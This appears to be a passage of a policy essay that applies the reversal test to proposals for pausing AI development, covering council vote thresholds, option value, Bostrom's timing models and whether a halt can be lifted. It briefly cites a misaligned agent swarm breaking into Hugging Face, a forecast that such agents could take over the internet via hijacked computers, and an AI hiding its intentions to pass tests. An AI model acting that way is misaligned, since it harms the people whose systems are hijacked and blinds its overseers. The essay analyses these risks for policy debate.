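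Some people would lower the ceiling. David Manheim, who took part in the debate, was surprised to find that a non-trivial group wanted to return to the time before GPT-4 for safety reasons, rather than because of jobs or copyright. They pass the test. Barnett and Scher (2025) very probably pass it too. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they call for the world to build an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to stop frontier AI, and then to use it until researchers have good reason to think it is safe to continue, possibly decades later. Their case depends on what superintelligence might do, so it would support a lower ceiling at least as well as today's. The treaty their institute drafted later in 2025 sets a training limit of 10^24 FLOP, far below what the largest training runs had already used.

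Supporters of a freeze at today's level can reply that people know roughly what harm existing systems do, because millions have used them, while nobody knows what the next ones will do. This meets the burden in principle, because it explains why the best ceiling might depend on the current level of AI. But a model released last month has hardly any record, so the argument supports a ceiling somewhat below the newest models, perhaps at last year's level.

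Supporters of a freeze can give a better reply by explaining where the danger begins. Amodei thinks the Hugging Face incident did minimal economic damage, but that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm of agents might take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers. Someone who accepts this estimate can argue that a freeze now would prevent a disaster, whereas going back a year would mean giving up useful systems to prevent very little harm. That argument passes the reversal test as long as the estimate holds up. Amodei doesn't use the estimate to argue for a freeze.

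Opponents of a ceiling want higher capabilities, so the reversal test poses no problem for them. They often argue that nobody will ever know when it is safe to end a freeze. A commenter on the LessWrong post replies that the problem is symmetric, asking "how will we ever know that it's safe to continue scaling?" The commenter also claims, too strongly, that scaling up reveals only whether we are still alive. The Hugging Face break-in taught researchers a good deal and killed nobody, so continuing does produce evidence, at some risk. Still, opponents apply a double standard if they demand a clear end date for a freeze but not for scaling.

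A critic should also check whether the proposed freeze would stop models from improving. A cap on computing power alone would not, as Finke warned. Suppose the computing power needed for a given ability halves every year. A model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 1.25 × 10^23 in three years, so holding abilities constant would mean cutting the limit to an eighth. Astral Codex Ten extends this trend to the point where training is possible on a laptop and governments must either restrict ordinary computers or give up. Supporters of a fixed limit are therefore choosing a slow rise in abilities, and they need to explain why that rise is better than a slightly slower or faster one.

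| Position | What its holders want | Do they have something to explain? |
|---|---|---|
| No Pause camp, 2023 | The rate of progress at the time | Yes, why that rate was right |
| Worried people in AI Impacts' account | Neither to speed AI up nor to slow it down | Only if they would refuse a free slowdown |
| Amodei, 2026 | Slower progress, short of a stop | No |
| Rao | A slower pace now for more speed later | No |
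| Trump, if he wants more speed | Faster progress | No |
| Freeze at GPT-4, 2023 | The newest level at the time | Yes, why not a lower or higher one |
| The group Manheim found | A level below GPT-4 | No |
| Barnett and Scher | A long worldwide halt | Probably not |

### The halt threshold

If someone tells the example council that six votes are too few to halt training, a supporter of the rule can ask her whether ten would be better. If she says no, she has to explain why the right number lies between six and ten, and if she picks eight, why she chose that number.

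She has one reason that no defender of a speed limit has. Among fifteen voters, eight is the only threshold that makes halting and continuing equally hard, so it would be no coincidence if eight were best. If she cares about treating the two options equally, that reason is enough. If she cares about results, she has to say how bad she thinks each of the two possible mistakes is. With the same figures as before (half of all models are dangerous and each member is wrong 30% of the time), eight works best only if missing a danger is between about 0.4 and 2.3 times as bad as a needless halt. Ten works best if a needless halt is 13 to 69 times as bad as a missed danger. Few people believe that, so she can easily reject ten. Six is harder to reject if she thinks a dangerous model might do permanent damage. Her best reply is that a needless halt may also do great harm, because six members could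 keep it going for years. She meets the burden with that reply if she is willing to put rough numbers on it.

Supporters of a six-vote threshold also have to explain why five would not be better still. On those figures, six stops being the best threshold once a missed danger is more than 69 times as bad as a needless halt, and supporters who talk about extinction presumably put the ratio far higher. At a thousand to one, the best threshold is four votes. But if only one model in a hundred is dangerous, the same ratio makes seven the best. Supporters of six can meet the burden by saying how common dangerous models are and how bad it would be to miss one, but not by appealing to extinction alone.

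Nobody has set up such a council, so eight is not the existing rule either. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, told the labs that they don't need anyone's permission to refrain from building superintelligence and can simply agree not to, according to 凤凰网. Any company can indeed stop its own training, but all frontier training stops only if every company agrees, so fifteen companies in effect have a halt threshold of fifteen. If each were independently 90% likely to agree, there would be a 21% chance that all fifteen would. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, compares the situation to a car with an accelerator and no brake pedal.

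A critic who calls six votes extreme and wants no change is therefore defending unanimity, and has to explain why requiring fifteen votes is better than requiring fourteen. If the companies judged models as well as the council's members do, unanimity would give the best results only if a needless halt were more than 60,000 times as bad as a missed danger. Nobody seems to argue that. Defenders of the present arrangement do better to argue that nobody has the right to stop a company or a country against its will. The reversal test doesn't apply to that argument, because it is about rights.

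### A chip shortage

An AI counterpart to the poisoned water in Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test could be an earthquake that damages the factories that make the most advanced chips. Developers everywhere would take two years to make the progress they would otherwise have made in one, and then the factories would reopen.

The critic asks whether governments should restore the old pace of progress during the shortage, for instance by paying for spare factories. The critic also asks whether governments that did nothing should keep progress slow as the shortage ends, by limiting training.

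| Restore the old pace during the shortage? | Keep progress slow afterwards? | What the answers suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A preference for the faster of the two paces. |
| No | Yes | A preference for the slower of the two paces. |
| Yes | Yes | Attachment to whichever pace the person has got used to. |
| No | No | Reluctance to act, or a belief that governments should not manage the pace. |

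The shortage is useful because no government imposed it and it affects everyone. Belrose's concerns about underground labs and fleeing researchers don't apply, and no country gains on another. People who opposed a pause but would welcome the lost year must have objected to bans rather than to slower progress. Those who would regret losing the year do prefer the old pace. Going by his essays, Amodei should welcome the delay, while Trump would presumably want to restore the old pace at once.

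Someone who answers yes twice may have a better reason than habit. Companies and workers adjust to a pace, and a sudden change in either direction hurts them. A flood of new chips could also cause the sort of jump that the overhang argument predicts, because researchers would have kept improving their methods during the shortage. The critic can ask whether this person would accept a return to the old pace spread over two years. If so, they were worried about the suddenness. If they would still keep progress slow, they need to explain why the slower pace is better now when it was worse two years ago. They might have learned, for example, that society coped much better with new models when they came less often.

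Someone who answers no to both questions needs a different follow-up, since both answers let them do nothing. Suppose governments had rationed chips during the shortage under a law that stays in force until somebody repeals it and would hold progress to the slower pace even after the factories reopen. Would they repeal it? If they would, they prefer the old pace and dislike only new restrictions. If they would neither pass such a law nor repeal it, they are probably avoiding the decision.

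In a closer copy of the original test, governments restore the old pace by building extra factories. When the damaged ones reopen, the world has more chips than ever, and progress would run faster than before the earthquake. Someone in the No Pause camp then has to choose between closing factories to return to the old rate and accepting a faster one. If they accept the faster rate, Bostrom and Ord would conclude that they have a strong reason to want more factories today. That conclusion is too quick, because the extra factories would already be paid for by then. But a person who accepts the faster rate can no longer say that the old one was best.

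The opposite shock may already have happened. If AI systems have been speeding up their own development since the summer, governments could ask the labs to return to the pace of spring 2026. Someone who would restore the old pace after a shortage but not after this acceleration prefers faster development. If they would restore it in both cases, they favor the spring pace in particular and should explain why it was right.

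### The wording check

Framing can also change how people judge a pause rule. Bostrom and Ord note that credit card companies once lobbied for shops to describe the difference between cash and card prices as a cash discount, never a card surcharge, because of customers' loss aversion. Expertise does not seem to prevent this. In another study they cite, doctors as well as patients changed their views on surgery and radiation for lung cancer when the odds were given as deaths instead of survivals.

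The example council's rule can be described in two ways that are equivalent as long as all fifteen members vote. To check whether framing affects someone's judgment, you can ask what they think of this rule: "Any six of the fifteen members can halt training." Some days later, with other questions in between, you can ask about this one: "Training continues only if ten of the fifteen members agree." Both questions should say that nobody will be absent. They should also avoid words like "minority" and "consent", which steer people before they have thought about the numbers.

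Someone who calls one version reckless and the other sensible is responding to the wording. The first version makes the halt seem to need justification, while the second makes training seem to need permission. When a person's verdict changes, the tester can show them both sentences together and ask which answer they want to keep. Some people will have misread one version, perhaps taking "only if ten agree" to mean that training stops whenever the council fails to meet, and the tester should clear that up before anyone mentions bias.

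The check is just as useful on people who already have a public position. If Forethought's two-thirds requirement for deployment is applied to the council, any six members can block a model. An official who supports that requirement but complains that six members can stop things has probably not noticed that the numbers are the same.

Reversal questions about the votes need the same care, because raising the halt threshold from six to seven lowers the number who must agree to continue from ten to nine. Someone who asks for "a few more votes" can sound moderate whether they want to make halting harder or continuing harder. The two numbers are equal only at eight.

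### Where the test gives no verdict

AI policy supplies several cases that bear out Clarke's doubts about how widely the reversal test applies.

The reversal test is not very informative when the proposed steps are very large. A person can reject both a worldwide halt lasting decades and an all-out race without having to explain why the present pace happens to be best. Amodei does this when he writes that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits and that building it too fast is reckless. Even if he had favored the present pace, rejecting both extremes would not have suggested status quo bias. To test for that bias, a critic needs to ask about a pace 10% slower and one 10% faster. Some choices, such as whether to build superintelligence at all, have no small step to ask about.

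The test also fails when rivals will not stop. Suppose two companies each earn 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one slows down, it earns 1 and the other earns 4. Each company earns more by racing whatever the other does, so both race. Without any bias, a company in this position can reject a slower pace because it would earn less, and a faster one because it already spends all it can afford. But the resulting pace may still be bad for both companies and for everyone else, so the critic has to apply the test to everyone's pace at once.

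That question can be pointless when countries compete. In October 2026, Trump turned down calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with six American technology companies instead, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). China had called the American labs' pacing proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to the title of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. An American official who slows only American labs changes who gets to advanced AI first as well as when it arrives. In one 2023 version of a pause, a West two years ahead of China would stop for slightly less than two years, just before it built dangerous AI. A longer pause would lose the lead and a shorter one would give up time for safety work, so rejecting both would be reasonable.

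Finally, some people value a rule for its fairness. Schwartzberg's objection to letting a few votes outweigh many would stand even if the six-vote rule prevented more disasters than a simple majority. Karpf mainly asks who should set the pace, and he could consistently object to the industry setting it at any speed. The reversal test can't show that either of them is biased. A critic can still ask how many extra accidents they would accept for a fairer rule. If they answer that a fairer rule would cause no extra accidents, they have made a claim about results that the test can examine.

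## Decide which reasons for favouring the current state are good

The reversal test can show that someone needs to give a reason, but not whether the reason they give is good. They might say "we have managed perfectly well without stronger systems" or "a stronger model could help someone build a biological weapon". A critic can tell these reasons apart by imagining that the other option is already in place, with everything else unchanged, and checking which option each reason then supports.

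Suppose stronger AI systems were already in use. The danger of weapons would be a reason to withdraw them, so it counts against them whether or not they are in use. "We have managed perfectly well" would become a reason to keep them, so it supports whatever exists, unless the speaker can say what the years of managing showed.

Nebel's question applies the same swap to a person, to find out what motivates them. Here the swap tests the reason itself, whoever gives it. A senator who dislikes all change may still repeat a sound argument about weapons, and the council should weigh that argument.

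Used alone, the swap is too strict. Nebel objects to the philosopher Dale Dorsey's principle that whether one outcome is better for you than another never depends on which is more likely to happen, because it would rule out good reasons. For example, the cost of converting gives Americans a reason not to adopt metric units, a reason they would not have if they already used them. So a reason that would favour the other option if that were the current one can still be good, provided it rests on a real cost of leaving the existing option or on a real value that existing things have, which an appeal to past spending does not.

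Four reasons for preferring today's AI to stronger systems have a fair chance of being good ones: waiting may teach us something, change is expensive, existing things deserve protection, and the alternative may be too risky.

### Waiting to find out

Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open while learning more, when one of the options cannot be undone. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*, developed the idea for environmental decisions, and the economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Damming a valley, for example, permanently destroys it. If people expect to learn more about what the valley is worth, leaving it wild for now is worth more than a comparison of average benefits suggests, because they can still build the dam later. The OECD notes that the argument depends on uncertainty, an irreversible step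 and an opportunity to learn.

Suppose the example council must decide whether to deploy a new model. With probability 0.8 the model is safe, and deploying it brings benefits worth 100. With probability 0.2 it is dangerous, and deploying it does permanent harm worth 200. A year of testing would reveal whether it is safe. If the council then deploys the model, the delay reduces the benefits by c.

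| What the council does | Safe model (0.8) | Dangerous model (0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploys now | 100 | −200 | 40 |
| Tests for a year, then decides | 100 − c | 0 | 0.8 × (100 − c) |

Waiting is better when 0.8 × (100 − c) is more than 40, that is, when c is below 50. If the delay reduces the benefit by 10, waiting is worth 72 on average. If it reduces the benefit by 60, waiting is worth 32, and the council should deploy despite a one in five chance of disaster. This comparison uses only averages, so waiting can be better even if the council isn't averse to risk.

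This reason still holds after the swap. If the model were already in use and the harm had not yet happened, the council could take it offline for the same year of testing. The calculation would be the same, except that c would include the trouble caused to users.

But the case for waiting depends on the testing. If the council will know no more in a year than it knows now, waiting is worth 40 − c, which is always worse than deploying today. If a test gives the right answer nine times in ten, waiting is worthwhile only when c is below about 38. At seven times in ten, the limit drops to about 6. If the test is right less than two thirds of the time, waiting is never better, because deployment would still be the better choice on average even after a failed test. Anyone who defends a halt by appealing to option value should therefore be able to say what the council will learn, from whom, and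 how reliable the answer will be.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985) later stressed, in *Quasi-Option Value*, that the 1974 result assumes "independent learning", meaning that information arrives over time whether or not anybody develops the land. Some knowledge about AI does arrive this way, from research on existing models, but some may come only from using the new one. Suppose use is the only way to find out, and the council tries the model on a tenth of its users for a year. If the harm is also a tenth as large, the trial is worth 76 − 0.72c. With c at 10 that is about 69, against 40 for full deployment and 30 for a wait that teaches nothing. Such a trial makes sense for a tutoring program whose mistakes affect only its pupils, but much less for a model that might copy itself onto other computers, since the harm would not stay within the tenth.

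The same argument can favour deployment. Suppose the council can withdraw the model after a year, and a dangerous model would do only 20 worth of harm by then. Deploying at once is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 20 = 76, which beats waiting if the delay costs more than 5. If the halt can't be undone, waiting removes the option to deploy later. A permanent halt is worth 0, less than the 40 from deploying now. With a delay cost of 10, the council should deploy now if the chance of the halt becoming permanent is above 44%.

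A halt has some permanent costs even when it ends on time. The OECD points out that investment and policy costs can be irreversible too, and mentions fishing fleets, since trawlers are hard to convert to other uses. Idle AI chips lose value as newer ones appear, and engineers who leave for other work may not come back. Companies face a similar problem when deciding whether to build a plant they could not resell. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how the environmental argument relates to the theory of such investments by the economists Dixit and Pindyck. A developer unsure about demand for its next data centre may also gain option value from waiting, apart from safety.

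### The price of changing

Nebel imagines a genie who offers the British Parliament a switch to driving on the right at no cost. The genie would reverse the road signs, and drivers would wake up with vivid memories of driving on the right. Many people would say that Parliament no longer has any reason to prefer the left.

A critic can ask supporters of a halt whether they would still object to stronger AI systems if a genie let schools, courts and employers adapt overnight. Anyone who still would is not mainly worried about the disruption of change. The critic should also ask opponents whether they would accept a halt if investors and staff recovered from it overnight. Stopping a training run and letting stronger systems arrive are both disruptive, so concern about disruption favours whichever causes less of it, and the answer may be very different for a six-month halt and a ten-year one.

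Transition costs recur when the technology keeps changing. Suppose a hospital pays 6 to adapt to a new model, each model is worth 1 more per month than the one before, and a new one comes out every four months. If the hospital adopts every release, it pays 6 each time for an improvement that earns only 4 before the next model appears. It does best by adopting every second release. For a user like this, transition costs are a reason to want developers to keep old models available, but hardly a reason to halt training.

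Some institutions have to adapt to a new AI model even if they don't use it. A bank has to keep up with attackers who use the newest model, and a school has to keep up with pupils who use it for homework. Only a slower pace for everyone would spare them the transition costs, so those costs are a much better argument for slowing AI down in their case than in the hospital's.

### Attachment to what already exists

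The philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defended "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something more valuable could replace it. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate this with a case in which Michelangelo could have made an even better sculpture than *David*, but only by destroying *David* and reusing its material. On Cohen's view he should have left *David* alone, because wanting the swap means caring about the beauty and not about the thing that has it. People can also value something for its connection to them, as a bride does her wedding dress.

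Nebel gives the example of Job, whose children die. God later gives him ten more, but they don't make up for the loss of the old ones. If the later children had been born first, Job would have had the same reason to keep them, so which children he prefers depends on which he had first. But his preference is based on the value of particular people, which is a much better basis than the fact that they came first.

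Nebel thinks this conservatism gives a partial defence to some people who fail the reversal test. Someone who would neither raise nor lower human intelligence might say that either change would damage an existing way of life. The defence is only partial because the benefits of a change may still outweigh the damage.

*Against Conservatism About Value*, a blog essay, objects that conservatism restates the bias as a principle. It argues that because people are irrationally attached to what exists, they would find Cohen's view convincing even if it were false. That is a good reason to trust the intuition less, but it doesn't show that the intuition is wrong. Evolution can explain why parents think their children matter, but few people conclude that the children don't matter. Nebel accepts that conservatism supports status quo bias, which is why he thinks the bias can be rational.

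The essay also poses a dilemma about how long a loss counts. If it counts only once, a large enough gain outweighs it. For example, if replacing your child did 1,000 units of harm, a new child who would be 1,500 units happier would justify it. If the loss counts for as long as the original would have lasted, a long series of replacements, each happier than the last, counts as worse than a single barely happy immortal. A commenter replies to the first problem that moderate conservatives can accept that a big enough improvement justifies a replacement, and deny only that a slight one does. This seems right. Cohen was a moderate in this sense. According to Pugh and colleagues, he allowed that greater value could outweigh the bias and held that justice always does, though people should still regret what they lost.

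It is harder to say what existing thing an AI halt would protect. Nobody values a training limit of 10^24 FLOP for its own sake. *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel 2021) distinguishes several kinds of conservatism and defends one on which we have reason to preserve a thing if its survival is good for it and it is worth caring about for its own sake. People clearly qualify, and on broader views so do friendships, works of art and ecosystems. Pleasures do not, since we willingly exchange one for a better one. Neither does the Nazi Party, because although its survival would be good for it, nobody should care about it for its own sake. A language or a craft might qualify, but today's level of AI capability would not.

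Nebel also describes a problem with the simplest version of the principle, on which we have reason to preserve any existing thing of value. Suppose All Souls, an Oxford college that Cohen wanted to preserve, became a Christian rock label. If the label had some value, the principle would give us reason to preserve it and none to bring the college back. Similarly, someone who opposed stronger AI on this principle would have reason to preserve it once it existed, if it had some value.

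History may explain much of the force of Cohen's examples. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, observes that people who care only about results can account for many of the examples by counting historical significance as part of a thing's value. Pugh and colleagues imagine that Michelangelo has just finished another sculpture and can immediately make a better one by destroying it. The case for keeping the new sculpture seems much weaker than the case for keeping *David*, which people have admired for centuries. By that standard, courts and universities have a strong claim to protection from disruptive technology, while arrangements from the past two or three years have a very weak one.

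Protecting something can still allow changes to it. Pugh and colleagues note that All Souls has acquired plumbing and electricity and is still All Souls, whereas a glass tower in the middle of its main quadrangle would be an intrusion. A council that took Cohen seriously would therefore consider how a model enters schools or courts, as well as whether it does. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has a more extreme worry, that radical enhancement would change people's outlook so much that they lost touch with what they now value. Davies (2017), in *Enhancement and the conservative bias*, doubts that cognitive enhancement or anti-ageing treatment would change people as severely as Agar predicts.

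Conservatism can favour faster progress. Pugh and colleagues argue that longer lives would conserve something of value, because ageing destroys people's abilities and eventually kills them. Anyone who wants to preserve existing things has to count both the people stronger AI might kill and those who will die of diseases it might have helped cure.

### Risk aversion and the cost of delay

A risk-averse person would rather have a guaranteed 50 than a coin toss for 100 or nothing. This preference passes the swap test, because the person wants the safer option whichever one is in place. But to defend the current state on these grounds, they have to show that it is the safer option.

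Nick Bostrom, who helped devise the reversal test, disputes that. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he points out that 170,000 people die every day and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person alive today has 40 years left. With it, medicine might hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which works out at about 1,400 years. If a launch has probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

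(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

and that is true whenever x is below about 97%.

The figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 33%. Bostrom also considers people who care less about later years. If each year counts 3% less than the one before, a 40-year life expectancy is worth about 18 years at full weight and a 1,400-year one about 33, so the break-even risk falls to 44%.

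Risk aversion also lowers the break-even risk. Bostrom says that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them, so he gives extra years less weight the longer a life gets. He takes his level of risk aversion from health economics, 0.26 on a standard scale, which lowers the break-even only to about 93%. But a person with that level would accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining years, which sounds high. Someone who would accept at most 7% has a level of about 0.9, and their break-even is about 30%.

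These break-even figures apply to a choice between launching now and never launching, so they are of little use for judging a halt that the council can lift. A launch at 90% risk might be better than never launching but far worse than launching in five years at 10% risk.

### Swift to harbour, slow to berth

Bostrom's later models allow for waiting. In the simplest of them, safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage every year, while people go on dying at the present rate, about 2.5% a year. Roughly speaking, waiting pays as long as each year's work removes more risk than the people who die that year lose. If p is the risk today and r is the rate at which it shrinks (0.69 for a risk that halves every year), the best time to wait is

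t = (1/r) × ln( p × (0.025 + r) / 0.0243 )

or zero if that comes out negative. The 0.0243 is the difference between the death rates before and after a successful launch. The formula gives these waits:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 2% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
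| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 20 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits are best when the risk is high and safety work is slow but still useful. Very fast work is soon done, and there is usually little point in waiting for work that achieves almost nothing.

People of different ages should prefer different waiting times. With a risk of 20% that halves every year, someone with about 8 years left does best to wait 5 months, and someone with 60 years left does best to wait 3.2 years. A council of mostly people in their sixties might prefer an earlier launch than students would, without either group being biased.

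Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety work progresses steadily. He expects it to speed up once developers have the actual system to study, and to slow down again after a year or so as the easier problems run out. A month of pausing therefore adds the most safety just after the system exists and before it is widely deployed. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": in several scenarios it is best to build the system sooner than developers otherwise would, and in these models the best pause often lasts between a few months and a few years.

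He also models a pause with tests. At the start, the developers think seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, are equally likely. They test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and it fails with a probability equal to its real risk. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. Under this policy, the launch usually comes within a year or two. This is the council's option value calculation with repeated and less reliable tests. It supports a rule that holds back a finished model until the evidence is good more than it supports a rule that stops training early.

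Bostrom limits the analysis in two ways. He writes that it does not by itself support any particular policy, because nobody controls the timing and a badly designed pause could do harm, for instance by becoming permanent. He also counts only people alive today. In 2003 he showed that if future generations count as well, even very long delays can be worth it. Suppose future people outnumber those alive today by a hundred to one and lose nothing from a delay. Then waiting another year is worth it if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than about 0.025 percentage points.

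### What the critics dispute

The mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the restriction to living people "a kind of deniability clause", because Bostrom can say that he only worked out what one moral view implies while readers take the result as advice. That may well happen, but a complaint about how people will use the figures doesn't show that the figures are wrong. Häggström is also appalled that the model sometimes favours launching at once at a risk of 95%. It does so because a 5% chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 70, more than the 40 that people would otherwise have, and waiting doesn't reduce the risk if safety work makes no progress. Anyone who finds the conclusion absurd has to reject the 1,400 years, the equal weight on distant years, or the idea that expected years of life are what matter.

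Häggström rejects the last of these. He thinks that ordinary people, asked what risk of extinction they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would not answer 95%, 20% or even 1%, but would find the question absurd. He has no survey to support this, though it is easy to believe. People want their children to grow up and the world to carry on, and a sum of life-years leaves much of that out. Bostrom considers people's concern for relatives, and thinks that the old caring for the young and the young caring for the old roughly cancel out, but he does not count a wish for humanity to continue.

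Häggström would require consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. This rule favours the current state whenever that majority is missing, so it deserves the same scrutiny as the example council's ten-vote threshold. The people who will die during a delay have not consented to the delay either. To treat building and delaying differently without omission bias, Häggström needs a reason why a risk imposed on everyone is worse than deaths that are already happening. Probably the best reason is that nobody can undo extinction, which is again an argument from option value.

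Other critics object that the model treats death as the worst outcome. A failed launch could also leave people alive under a ruler nobody can ever remove. If one failure in ten led to lives as long as the good ones, and as bad as those are good, the break-even in the simple model would fall from 97% to 88%. If every failure did, it would fall to 49%.

Some also complain that the paper neglects other ways to save the dying, such as research on ageing. Bostrom does consider this in a variation on the main models. He calculates that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait would carry a smaller risk of death than a ten-year wait does now. Someone who wants a long halt therefore has good reason to support medical research that doesn't depend on stronger AI.

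### The option to halt may not last

Bostrom's advice to move quickly and pause late works only if a late pause is still possible. Barnett, whose institute drafted the treaty to halt large training runs, doubts that it will be. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could become unable to restrain AI even if they later wanted to.

His main worry is that training is much easier to control than use. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can run on a few. Its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are easy to copy. Those of the best openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. A government that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to its rivals that no copy survived. Better algorithms also weaken any fixed limit on training. He cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability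 falls between threefold and sixtyfold a year.

Barnett rates how hard each of these changes would be to reverse. He thinks progress in algorithms and the creation or release of a dangerous model are almost impossible to reverse. The spread of untracked chips and society's growing dependence on AI would be difficult to reverse, while company lobbying and states' refusal to allow inspections are reversible. He says nobody knows where the points of no return are, so he wants governments to act before they see clear signs.

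In the option value calculation, this adds the chance that the council learns that a model is dangerous but can no longer keep it out of use. Suppose the council lets developers train the model and then tests it for a year, and the delay reduces the value by 10. Tests on the real model are always right, but the council can keep a dangerous model out of use only with probability s. This plan is worth 72 − 40 × (1 − s) on average. The council could instead halt before training and rely on a year of research without the model. If that research gives the right answer nine times in ten, the halt is worth about 61, and training first is better only if s is above about 72%. If the research is right only seven times in ten, the halt is worth about 38, which is less than deploying the model untested, and training first is the best of the three plans if s is above 20%.

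Bostrom and Barnett could agree on every line of that calculation and still disagree about AI. Bostrom expects researchers to learn far more from the finished system than from anything earlier, which makes research without it unreliable. Barnett expects that containing a dangerous system would be prohibitively hard, which makes s low. Evidence about either expectation would do more to settle their disagreement than arguing over who is attached to the status quo.

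The ability to halt passes the swap test, since people who want training to continue today may want to stop it later if the evidence changes. Barnett doesn't ask for a halt yet, but he wants governments to track AI chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, develop ways to monitor how chips are used, require companies to report what their models can do, and start talks between the United States and China. These measures also avoid a danger Bostrom lists, that a pause made too early seems pointless and leaves people less willing to pause when it matters.

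Barnett describes the costs of building the means to halt AI as relatively small, but Bostrom warns that the apparatus needed to enforce a pause could push the world in a more totalitarian direction. Chips that must report their location to run would be useful to any government that wanted to control computing for other reasons, and it might not give that power up. Governments that build the means to halt AI should therefore expect that the monitoring may be hard to undo, and limit from the start who can use it and for what.

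## Check whether a halt could be lifted again

Governments that wait too long may lose the ability to halt AI, but governments that do halt it may be unable to start again. Once the example council has halted training, the halt continues unless a motion to lift it passes. People who had no view on it beforehand will arrange their work around it, and some of them will defend it. Bostrom's timing models mostly favour a pause lasting between a few months and a few years, so a rule that makes a pause easy to start and very hard to end could produce a longer pause than those models support.

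### How a short halt becomes a long one

A contributor to the September 2023 debate argued that governments would extend a temporary moratorium by default. If the halt ends only when companies prove that their next systems are safe, the proof may never come, because an AI system that was hiding its intentions could behave as well in tests as a harmless one. The contributor doubted that companies could meet this standard in decades, let alone six months. Compute overhang adds to the problem, because officials who fear a jump in capabilities when a halt ends will keep extending it. The contributor estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years.

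The main example is Germany, where the government announced a three-month moratorium after the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011 and shut down the country's oldest reactors. They never reopened, and the last of the others closed in 2023. But a 2002 law had already committed Germany to giving up nuclear power, and the government had relaxed it only months before the accident. The moratorium returned the country to a policy that many people already supported. The example shows that a short halt can become permanent when a strong movement wants it to, but not that halts last by default.

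Two earlier moratoriums ended when narrower rules replaced them. In 1974 biologists stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scher and colleagues describe how a conference at Asilomar the next year produced voluntary guidelines, which still prohibited the most dangerous experiments. In 2014 the American government stopped funding some research that makes viruses more dangerous, and it resumed in 2017. Three years may be quick for virology but would be a very long time in AI. Bans on human cloning have lasted for decades, perhaps because they cost few companies much money. These cases aren't a random sample, so they can't show how often halts last, but they do suggest asking what would replace an AI halt.

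Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium may turn into "a de facto permaban", or that governments may keep extending it without ever making it formally permanent. He compares one of two ways this could happen to a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water. Each time the launch date arrives, officials think "not today" and choose a new date.

A halt could also become permanent without any weakness of will. Suppose the people who control the decision are never very old or very sick, so waiting a few decades is in their own interest. By the time those decades have passed, a new generation is in charge and has the same reasons to wait. The launch never happens, even if nobody has status quo bias and every group reasons well about its own interests.

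### Pressure to restart

Supporters of a pause often worry that it would end too soon. Scher and colleagues want their draft treaty to withstand short-term pressure to relax its limits, so amending it requires consensus on an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. They also want barriers to leaving, because if one country left to race for superintelligence, others might follow. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to satisfy whatever condition ends a halt, whether or not that achieves the condition's purpose.

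Past halts partly support this reply. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. The contributor to the 2023 debate counted this moratorium among those that became lasting bans, because a 1963 treaty prohibited tests above the ground. However, underground testing continued for decades. Countries can also leave treaties of unlimited duration, as the United States did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019.

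The contributor also thought that any country that broke a worldwide halt could become enormously rich, and that sustaining one for more than a few decades would probably require a global police state. If that is right, a halt will collapse if governments neglect it. The argument is therefore strongest for a very tightly enforced halt and much weaker for the looser halts governments are more likely to agree on.

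Bostrom's comparison of different pauses supports the same conclusion. A company that uses some of its technological lead to pause and test a model has to resume when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer than it should, especially if it comes from a political movement that has made the idea of superintelligence shameful. A worldwide prohibition has the greatest risk of becoming permanent because development can't continue anywhere. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay except where one actor dominates or an international body has broad discretion over timing. The example council would be such a body if every country able to train advanced AI obeyed it.

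Competition can end a halt whether or not the danger has passed. A rival that breaks an agreement early does so because it sees an advantage, and the others then have to decide quickly whether to follow. So even people who are sure that a halt could not last for ever have a reason to want a good procedure for ending it.

### Votes to restart and votes to renew

If each member of the example council independently favours restarting with probability 0.5, the council has a 15% chance of reaching the ten votes needed to restart. At 0.6 the chance is 40%, and at 0.7 it is 72%. So even if members favour restarting by three to two on average, the halt is more likely to continue than to end.

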